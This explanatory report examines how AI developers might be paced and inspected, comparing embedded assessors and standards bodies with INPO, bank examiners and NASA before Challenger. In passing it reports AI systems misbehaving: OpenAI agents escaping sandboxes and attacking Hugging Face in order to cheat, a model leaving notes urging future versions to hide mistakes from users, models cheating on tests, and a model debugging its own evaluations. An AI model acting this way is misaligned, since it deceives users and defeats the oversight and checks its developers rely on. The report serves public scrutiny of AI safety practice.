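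On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, alleging that their leaders' public agreement with Amodei was part of an illegal deal. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, but in the two-developer example, a company that does so ends up with 1.5.

Competitors and political opponents also suspect the companies' motives. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety and said the real dispute is over who writes the rules. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could afford to comply. Amodei has replied that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies,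 according to Fortune (2026).

Safety rules can favor either the leading AI companies or their smaller competitors, depending on the rule. A limit on the most capable models restrains the leaders first and gives smaller companies time to catch up. An expensive audit for every developer is harder on smaller companies and helps the leaders stay ahead. Companies can also use a shared standard as an excuse to do no more than it requires. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that European regulators fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to reduce emissions further than the law demanded.

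Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require the pause, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. This would also answer part of Gomez's complaint, since elected officials would write the rule.

### Washington, Nvidia and China

The Trump administration has refused. The president called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", and Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". When AI companies asked for an exemption from antitrust law, the administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

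Yet the same administration had delayed particular models. In mid-2026 Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 because of officials' concerns, Fortune reports. The government can evidently slow a developer down when it sees a threat to national security, but it has not accepted a general rule. The Democrats' victories in November's midterm elections may reopen that question.

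Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called the warnings "irresponsible" and said that predictions of human extinction are "not grounded on science". Nvidia would sell fewer chips if developers slowed down, but that does not make him wrong. His objection is a fair challenge to the most extreme forecasts, but it is weaker against a case for pacing based on agents breaking into other companies, which has already happened.

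Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a subtler objection, arguing that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models because consumers will not buy a dangerous product. This argument fits the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra quite well, but it does not cover the harm to Hugging Face, which was caused by a model that OpenAI never intended to sell.

Chinese developers are the hardest problem for any American agreement. Amodei estimates that their models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones, and he would like an extra year or two for safety work. If Chinese companies kept their present pace, a delay that long would use up the American lead. He proposes to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking an agreement with its government. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions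 anyway.

Chinese state media see the plan as an attempt to hold their country back. China Daily compared it to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The two halves of Amodei's answer are in tension, because a government that expects the chip restrictions to continue whatever it does has less reason to agree to slow down. A short delay such as Anthropic's six weeks avoids most of this problem. A delay of a year or more would need either China's agreement or much better evidence that Chinese developers could not catch up in the meantime.

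## Peer inspection and embedded assessors

A developer that slows down for safety can't easily tell whether its rivals are being equally careful, a problem OpenAI complained about in November. American nuclear operators had a similar problem in 1979, when the accident at Three Mile Island damaged public confidence in all of them. Within months they set up INPO to inspect one another's plants. Some writers now want AI developers to do the same. So far, developers have instead invited in outside researchers, on terms that vary with the researcher's organization.

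### How INPO works

INPO is a private non-profit organization in Atlanta, and the operators pay for it. An inspection works like this:

1. Roughly every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people spends about two weeks at a plant. INPO's staff lead it, but several members are on loan from other operators. They know how a good plant runs, and they take ideas home with them.
2. The team mostly watches people work. Its members sit in on control room shifts, follow maintenance crews and see how operators handle a simulated emergency. They judge all this against INPO's own standards, which ask for more than the NRC's rules do.
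3. The team tells the plant's managers what is wrong, and they must answer with a plan to fix it. The next team checks whether the plan worked.
4. INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and gives the result to the company's chief executive. The rating is confidential, but at a private annual meeting the chief executives see how one another's plants scored.
5. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the insurer that the operators own, covers only INPO members and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

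Between visits, INPO collects reports of faults from every plant and tells the other plants what to do about the serious ones. Visiting teams then ask what the plant did about the last warning, so managers can't simply ignore it.

INPO also supports a board that accredits each plant's training programmes and can put a poor one on probation. The NRC relies heavily on this accreditation. Futurism reports that Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said the agency has in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO.

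The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by 2000. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators had financial reasons to keep reactors running.

### Why operators listened

The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident anywhere could end the whole industry. Each company therefore had a selfish reason to care about safety at the others, and the chief executives of careful companies had a reason to pressure those of careless ones at the annual meeting.

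Rees did not think peer pressure was enough by itself. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant for years, with little effect on the company that ran it. After the NRC closed the plant in 1987, INPO wrote to the company's leaders that the company's management needed fundamental change, and the president and chairman soon left. INPO's advice had much more influence once the regulator had shown what would happen to a company that ignored it.

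After the Bhopal disaster, American chemical companies set up a similar programme, Responsible Care, but at first it had no outside inspections or real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than companies that had not joined. Both industries had suffered a frightening accident, so fear alone does not explain why INPO did better.

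### What INPO missed

INPO's teams visited Davis-Besse while acid from leaking coolant was eating into the reactor's lid, but they did not find the damage before 2002. The NRC did not find it either, although it had warned operators in 1988 that such leaks could corrode steel. Peer inspectors can miss the same problems as the people they inspect, particularly when everyone in the industry has grown used to small leaks. INPO responded by telling every plant to examine its own safety culture, and in 2004 it published principles for a strong one.

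Confidentiality is another weakness. Managers speak more openly to inspectors who won't publish what they hear, but people living near a badly rated plant never learn its rating. A public interest group sued to see INPO reports that the NRC held, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could keep them secret.

INPO also depends on every operator joining, and membership is voluntary. Until recently every operator had joined, but only one of nine nuclear start-ups that hope to power data centres had done so by 2026, according to Futurism, citing E&E News. Morris said such businesses will question anything that does not directly contribute to profit. If Rees is right, the established operators should be alarmed, because an accident at a start-up could close their plants too, but they have apparently been unable to persuade the other eight to join.

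### Victor and Bhardwaj

David Victor, a professor of public policy at UC San Diego, proposed an AI version of INPO in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026. He sits on INPO's independent advisory board, so he knows the organization well but is not a neutral judge of it.

Victor separates two jobs of regulation, learning about new risks and punishing companies that break rules. INPO does the first, and he thinks AI developers need the same thing, starting with a few big companies working in the United States. He expects INPO's use of peer inspectors to fail in AI because companies will not lend their best engineers to inspect a competitor, or let a competitor's engineers see their secrets. He would instead hire full-time inspectors from among the many good engineers who worry about AI, and pay them well enough to stay.

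This change is sensible, but a permanent AI inspector would gradually lose touch with the work, as the staff of an independent technical authority might. Borrowed nuclear inspectors return to their own plants with current knowledge. Fixed terms followed by a return to research would help, if developers agreed to hire people who had inspected their rivals.

Victor is more worried about the lack of a threat from government. In KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, he said that nearly all successful self-regulation happened because a government was ready to step in. American electricity companies, for example, organized to make the grid more reliable after a huge blackout in the Northeast, because they expected rigid rules otherwise. He also conceded that INPO deals with the risks of operating a technology, while some of the risks of AI come from inventing it. For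 those he would look to other fields, such as genetic engineering.

In October, Akhil Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* also called the AI companies hostages of one another. Rees's operators feared that a rival's accident would ruin them, and Bhardwaj similarly thinks a bad enough accident could cost the AI companies their credibility and land them in court. But he also gives other reasons. If one company pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel they have to follow, and if one releases a dangerous model without safeguards, others may take it as permission. These two effects give a company a reason to race as well as a reason to inspect its rivals.

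Whether AI developers are hostages in Rees's sense depends on what a rival's accident would cost them. Suppose that joining an inspection scheme costs a developer $50 million a year and cuts the chance of a serious accident at a rival from 4% to 3%. The scheme pays for itself only if such an accident would cost the developer more than $5 billion. If the rival's customers would switch to the developer, the developer might profit from the accident.

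The evidence so far is mixed on whether people distinguish between developers. Investors still rushed to buy Anthropic's shares after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but the lawsuit that Public Citizen and three other groups filed in November named several developers together. A much worse accident would probably make the public less willing to distinguish between them, but by then it would be late to start inspecting.

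### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of body in July 2026. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Finra), a private organization that regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight. According to TechCentral, the government would back the AI body and developers would fund it. Independent technical experts would make up most of its board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community.

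At first, developers would voluntarily submit their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for deception. If the tests proved reliable, the government could require any such model to pass them before entering the American market, wherever it was developed. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea within a day. Amodei wanted a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. Hassabis hoped the body would be running before the end of the year. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been working to create a standards body. The body's powers are still only proposed, and it does not appear to have published a membership list or reviewed a model.

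Finra is much stronger than the first stage of Hassabis's plan. The law requires most American brokers to join it, and it can fine them or ban them from the business. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, says international banking standards worked because ignoring them carried real penalties. TechCentral quotes him as saying that under voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard".

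The plan's timing is a bigger weakness. A test 30 days before release would not have covered the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on a company's monitors and procedures as much as on the model. An inspector who sees only the finished model cannot examine those monitors or procedures.

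### OpenAI's first embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access to its models, data and staff. On 12 September, after Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded assessors, Altman said OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November.

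| Assessor | What it examines | Length | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly undermine the people controlling them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with six people | Code, training data, partly trained models and monitoring records, for agreed models and periods |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that its own tests may have missed | None announced | Partly trained models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
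| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety cases |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | None announced | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, without further detail |

During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide mistakes from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which cites OpenAI's published findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions about such behavior: whether training rewards it, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

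METR can set its own priorities within the one training run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this first assessment is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two have only preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors. Goodfire's work mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. thezvi says this looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

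OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is embarrassing. It can also ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, from Apollo's two public reports.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor in August to save computing power. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, perhaps from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may publicly say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but readers would not know what had been left out.

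In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce is unusually frank about the pilot's terms. It takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve each of Transluce's embedded staff. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. However, it cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public would not learn from its report about a fault in a model like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

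The unredacted report will go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. This is probably the best feature of the arrangement, because somebody with the power to act will see all of the evidence.

### Altman's pledge and the critics

Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She told NPR that such conversations "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio). Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly (Boise State Public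 Radio). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each different terms.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also connected the programme to its commitments under the White House accord, which are weaker than what Altman had promised. The reply is a reasonable defence of starting small, but it does not explain why Altman promised more. Judging by the published terms, he has not yet kept that promise.

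OpenAI does have good reasons for some of the limits. Each outside team with access to an unreleased model gives thieves another way they might get it. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

More access would also be of little use without enough time. Four months is a great improvement on the six days that METR and Redwood's investigators spent at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. They had to delegate much of their reading to AI agents whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a person's. According to Mother Jones, one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong or missing key details.

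The most serious complaint, noted by thezvi, is that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. They mostly study models and the tests for them, while an INPO team studies people at work. An INPO-style team at OpenAI would sit with the on-call staff at night, watch an alert arrive and see whether anyone stopped the run. In June the alert worked but the staff let the run continue, a weakness that even a perfect assessment of the model would not have found.

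### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

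Anthropic can't veto what METR concludes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. For an engineer with something awkward to say, this is much better than a rule that only approved employees may talk to the evaluators.

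Other evaluators have more limited roles. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish. Faculty, owned by the consulting company Accenture, will test models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, which has an interest in finding problems before agents leave a developer's systems.

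These terms were negotiated. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic later became more open. Anthropic still chose its evaluator. METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but it describes them as external reviews. Nobody can tell how well the embedded team's protections work until it publishes something unwelcome to Anthropic.

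### What happens after a bad result?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who sometimes work full-time inside large banks. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law scholar and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, rejects the comparison. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a summary of a CNBC report, she said examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, replace its managers or close. AI evaluators can only investigate and report. She thinks they resemble an internal compliance department if the company picks them, controls what they see and may ignore them.

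| Model | Who inspects | What they see | Who learns the result | What follows a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Its own staff and people from other operators | The plant and its staff at work | The operator and other chief executives; NRC staff may read reports | Pressure from peers, higher premiums, and possibly attention from the NRC |
| Bank examiners | Government officials | Internal systems and staff | The bank and its regulator | Binding orders, up to closure |
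| Hassabis's proposal | A standards body that developers fund | Models shortly before release | Not settled | Nothing binding at first; later, no entry to the US market |
| OpenAI's assessors | Four organizations that OpenAI chose | Agreed models, data and staff | OpenAI, and the public after redactions; in Transluce's case also a board committee | OpenAI decides |
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR staff | Most of what internal risk assessors see | Anthropic, and the public after narrow redactions | Anthropic decides |

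Hill is right about the difference in power, but INPO's inspectors can't close a plant either. Their reports matter because they reach people who can act on them, including rival chief executives, an insurer and, in the background, the NRC. An AI evaluator's report reaches mainly the public, which can complain or switch to another product. Publication therefore matters more for AI than it did for INPO, because confidentiality mostly protects the developer if nobody else can act on the report.

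Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models for several developers, told CNBC that evaluators have no veto but can force a company to make an informed decision. After evaluators report their findings, executives can't plausibly say they didn't know. That would help in a case like OpenAI's July outage, when leaders lacked information that their staff had. It would help much less if leaders knew about a danger and wanted to proceed anyway.

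INPO's inspectors also see dozens of plants, so they know what good practice looks like and can tell one operator how another solved the same problem. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and could in principle do the same for AI developers. But Clubic reports that the team at Anthropic works behind an information barrier, and that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what it sees. The barrier protects trade secrets, and Anthropic would probably not have admitted the team without it. The agreements could still make one exception, letting the team disclose a weakness in a sandbox or monitor if another developer is likely to have the same one.

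## Whether AI developers resemble NASA before Challenger or a high-reliability organization

Many observers have already judged AI developers, often comparing them with NASA before January 1986, when the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. But outside evaluators have only just begun to see how the developers' staff respond to warnings.

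The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the accident in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), coined the term *normalization of deviance* for the gradual acceptance of a known departure from a standard because nothing bad has yet followed. She described a definite sequence of events, but critics of AI developers sometimes use the term loosely.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

NASA's contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets in sections and sealed each joint with a pair of rubber O-rings. The designers did not expect hot gas from the burning fuel to damage the rings. Ignition tests in 1977 had already shown that the joints did not always seal properly, according to Budimir (2026), in *Looking back on the 40th anniversary of the Challenger disaster*. The problem then developed like this:

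1. An anomaly appeared. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eaten into a ring.
2. Engineers analysed it. They cut into rings on purpose, and found that the gas had gone only about a third as deep as the cut needed to make a ring fail.
3. NASA accepted it. Officials called the difference a safety factor of three and kept flying.
4. It recurred. Gas damaged rings on several later flights, including most of those in 1985.
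5. It became the new baseline. NASA now compared each damaged ring with earlier damage, when the design called for none. In mid-1985, after gas had burned through one ring and reached its backup, NASA formally restricted further launches. It then waived the restriction for six flights in a row.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission on the accident, rejected the claimed safety factor of three. If engineers design a bridge not to crack and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the design has failed. The bridge does not have a safety factor of three just because it is still standing. OECD's *Reflections on safety*, an essay from early 2024 by a former spacecraft test engineer, quotes his remark that such damage and leaks "are warnings that something is wrong".

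Nobody had to break a rule for this to happen, because NASA's staff reported the damage, reviewed it and followed the procedure for accepting a risk. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, stress Vaughan's finding that the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. Vaughan was arguing against the idea that they were "amoral calculators", managers who knew the danger and decided the benefits were worth it.

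### The night before the launch

According to Lingenfelter's *Challenger* (2026), the coldest launch before the disaster had taken place at 53°F (12°C), and more gas had leaked past the O-rings on that flight than on any other. The forecast for 28 January was far colder. In a teleconference the evening before, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, and their managers at first agreed.

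NASA's managers, who had already postponed the launch five times, challenged the evidence. The Greek news site iefimerida's *Από την προειδοποίηση στην έκρηξη* reports that they asked the engineers to prove the rings would definitely fail. Brian Russell, then a programme manager at Thiokol, says nobody could have done so, because an engineer can show only that the risk is rising dramatically. Thiokol's executives talked privately, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineer's hat and put on his manager's hat. The head of engineering gave way, and Thiokol approved the launch.

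NASA normally required a contractor to show that a launch was safe, but the night before the Challenger launch, the engineers had to show that it was unsafe. With the burden of proof reversed, if nobody knew whether a seal would hold, the shuttle would launch instead of staying on the ground.

The engineers would have had a stronger case if they had made more use of the undamaged flights. Their charts concentrated on flights with damaged rings, and one of those had launched in warm weather, so the cold did not look decisive. In the type of joint that failed, all four of the coldest launches had damaged rings, compared with three of about 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the seven damaged flights including all four of the coldest was well under 1%. The commission found that nobody had carefully analysed this history.

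NASA's most senior officials approved the launch without knowing that Thiokol's engineers had objected. Vaughan uses the term *structural secrecy* for the way information gets lost as it passes between departments and up the hierarchy, even when nobody hides it. Similarly, OpenAI's leaders handled an outage in July 2026 without knowing about the agents' message board.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

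Feynman reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on any given flight at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one. It eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68.

The managers could point to 24 flights without a loss. But if the engineers were right, the chance of 24 such flights in a row was still:

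(1 − 0.01)²⁴ ≈ 0.79

If the managers were right, the chance of 24 flights without a loss was nearly 1. Such a record was also likely if the engineers were right, so it hardly favoured either estimate. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should have been only about 56% confident in the managers' figure after those flights. The loss of *Challenger* on the 25th flight was 1,000 times as likely on the engineers' estimate as on the managers'.

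The damaged O-rings were much better evidence about risk than the number of safe flights, because they showed how NASA could lose a shuttle. Similarly, an AI developer can learn more about risk from how its agents get out of sandboxes than from how many models it has released without a catastrophe.

### Verdicts from people who left

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he co-led a team researching how to control AI systems much smarter than people. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

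William Saunders, who had left the same team that February, said he had asked himself whether OpenAI was more like the Apollo programme or the *Titanic*. He said Apollo had enough redundancy to bring its astronauts home when something went wrong, while the *Titanic* had too few lifeboats because people trusted the ship. He came to think OpenAI was closer to the *Titanic*. Both men knew the company well, but they were describing OpenAI before it had agents that could attack other companies.

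People have also left Anthropic, which has the best reputation for safety among the large developers. Sharma, who had led its safeguards research, resigned in February 2026. Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". In the quoted passages he names no decision that Anthropic got wrong, so they are evidence of pressure but not of how the company responded to it. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October, more specifically described a culture that waits for problems to appear.

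People who resign are more likely than those who stay to think badly of their employer. Their statements can identify a problem but cannot show how many of their colleagues see it.

### Drift, immaturity or deliberate choice

Some critics who compare AI developers with NASA think the developers have drifted from a safety standard, others think they never had one, and others think executives knew the risk and took it.

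*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) contains some of the best evidence of drift. It quotes an anonymous OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while" at the company. Models had broken out of sandboxes before, and staff tried to patch the hole each time but could never patch everything. NASA likewise repaired its boosters after each flight without fixing the cause of the damage.

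*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who argues that companies let unreliable models take consequential actions and then gradually stop checking them because "it worked last time". Rehberger was particularly worried about attackers who hide instructions in text that a model reads, so his argument applies more directly to how companies use models than to how developers train them.

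A forum essay from spring 2026, *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, accuses Anthropic of drift. Anthropic itself disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software for the model's own evaluations, and said it was monitoring the risk that a misaligned model could influence its own tests. The essay responds that NASA had also documented its damaged O-rings. The criticism is fair because disclosing a conflict does not remove it, but one case does not establish a trend.

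The essay flatters Apollo too much when it says NASA never redefined a milestone to suit the schedule. NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon in December 1968 partly because the lander it had planned to test first was late. NASA took a large risk under competitive pressure, and the mission succeeded.

Other critics think the developers are immature. Joshua Saxe, a security executive, said OpenAI's security was about what he would expect from a laboratory that had grown at a "blistering pace". Heidy Khlaaf, who once audited systems for nuclear plants and has worked for OpenAI as a contractor, told Booth that the nuclear and technology industries have very different ideas of what is safe. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect important systems from the internet, whereas OpenAI's test environment could reach a service for downloading software.

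*We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the harshest version of this argument. It contrasts AI developers with American aviation, where investigators write nearly 200 pages about a single fatal accident. It also cites NASA favorably for requiring that a crewed launch have at most a 1-in-270 chance of killing the crew. Amodei has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and even 10% is 27 times NASA's limit.

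The two numbers are not quite comparable, since Amodei was forecasting the outcome of AI as a whole and NASA was setting a limit for one launch. But no developer has published a limit as definite as NASA's. The supplement also says that no developer is "being even mildly cautious", which is hard to reconcile with the pauses of 2026, although it argues that nobody could build superintelligence safely with current methods, however careful they were.

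Most of the evidence of a deliberate choice comes from a New York Times report of 29 September 2026, which DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. According to the report, two employees emailed executives months before the attack on Hugging Face to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring new models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees say OpenAI added no security protocols in response.

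OpenAI's spokesperson said the company takes security concerns seriously, has internal channels for raising them and has slowed some development. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, but says its reporters saw the messages.

The AI critic Gary Marcus called for OpenAI's management to go. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), he compared the emails to the Ford Pinto scandal, in which Ford was accused of deciding that paying for deaths would cost less than fixing the car's fuel tank. That comparison casts managers as amoral calculators, a type Vaughan did not find at NASA. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who focus on the agents' behavior and overlook management's decisions may help the company defend itself. Talk of normalization could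 have the same effect, because it spreads responsibility across the organization.

The emails do not show whether OpenAI's executives deliberately took a known risk or gradually came to treat it as normal. NASA's managers also heard a clear warning, had a schedule to keep and sincerely disagreed with the engineers. To show that the choice was deliberate, an investigator would need evidence that the executives expected something like the July attack and thought the time saved was worth it.

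None of these critics considers any of the developers a high-reliability organization, but some observers have noticed traits of one. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that some praised OpenAI for disclosing the attack frankly. David Krueger, who runs a group that campaigns to end the race to build such systems, thought the disclosure deserved no celebration. He has a point that honesty does not make up for the attack, but high-reliability practice depends on treating honest reports as good news.

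### Safety indexes and ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as governance and risk assessment, from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in each area from A to F, and the institute averaged their grades.

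Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). No company scored above a C- on existential safety. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the experts disagreed. It also campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023. Krueger is one of the seven experts.

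SaferAI, a non-profit, rates companies mainly on their published policies for finding and reducing risks. In its July 2025 ratings, no company scored above "weak". SaferAI's founder said that Google scored comparatively low, despite doing some good safety research, because its policies contain few firm commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly scores 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

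In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a tracker that tests how AI models behave, including how often they cheat to get a high score. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the results.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | SaferAI, July 2025 | Cheating in Gray Swan's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66 out of 4) | 35% | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) |
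| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 33% | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 20% | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Meta | Fourth place | 22% | Not reported |
| xAI | F | 18% | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

A test of a finished model is weak evidence of how its developers respond to warnings. OpenAI has the lowest cheating rate in the table, but its agents carried out the year's most serious known attack, and they did it in order to cheat. OpenAI may have trained the later model better because of the attack. Google's figure is for one of its smaller models, and another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, did best at resisting hidden instructions.

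Documents have a similar limitation, because a published framework shows what management provides but not how staff respond. A company could quickly raise its SaferAI score by publishing firmer promises. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the institute's scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use either. The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Less than six weeks after that date, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

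Indexes are better at detecting changes in what companies promise. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a dangerous threshold. It also advised OpenAI to stop letting its leaders overrule the Safety Advisory Group. An outsider reading NASA's procedures in 1985 would probably have rated the agency highly, but its waivers for the booster joints would have been a good reason to lower that rating.

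### Judging the developers feature by feature

The table compares three developers with NASA before *Challenger* and with an HRO. "Unknown" means that there is too little public evidence to judge.

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are anomalies accepted or investigated? | Like NASA before the July attack; closer to an HRO since | Mixed: it searched old transcripts for breaches, but let a model debug its own evaluations | Unknown |
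| Who has the burden of proof? | Like NASA in June, when staff let a run continue because the danger was uncertain; new rules reverse this | Mixed: its 2025 framework put it on those who wanted to release, but it has since dropped its pledge to pause | On those who want to release a dangerous model, on paper; practice unknown |
| How does it handle dissent? | Like NASA, by the accounts of staff, which OpenAI disputes | Mostly unknown; it encourages staff to talk to METR | Unknown |
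| Will it stop? | Closer to an HRO since July, though its pauses followed escapes | Closer to an HRO: it delayed a training run without a new incident | Unknown |
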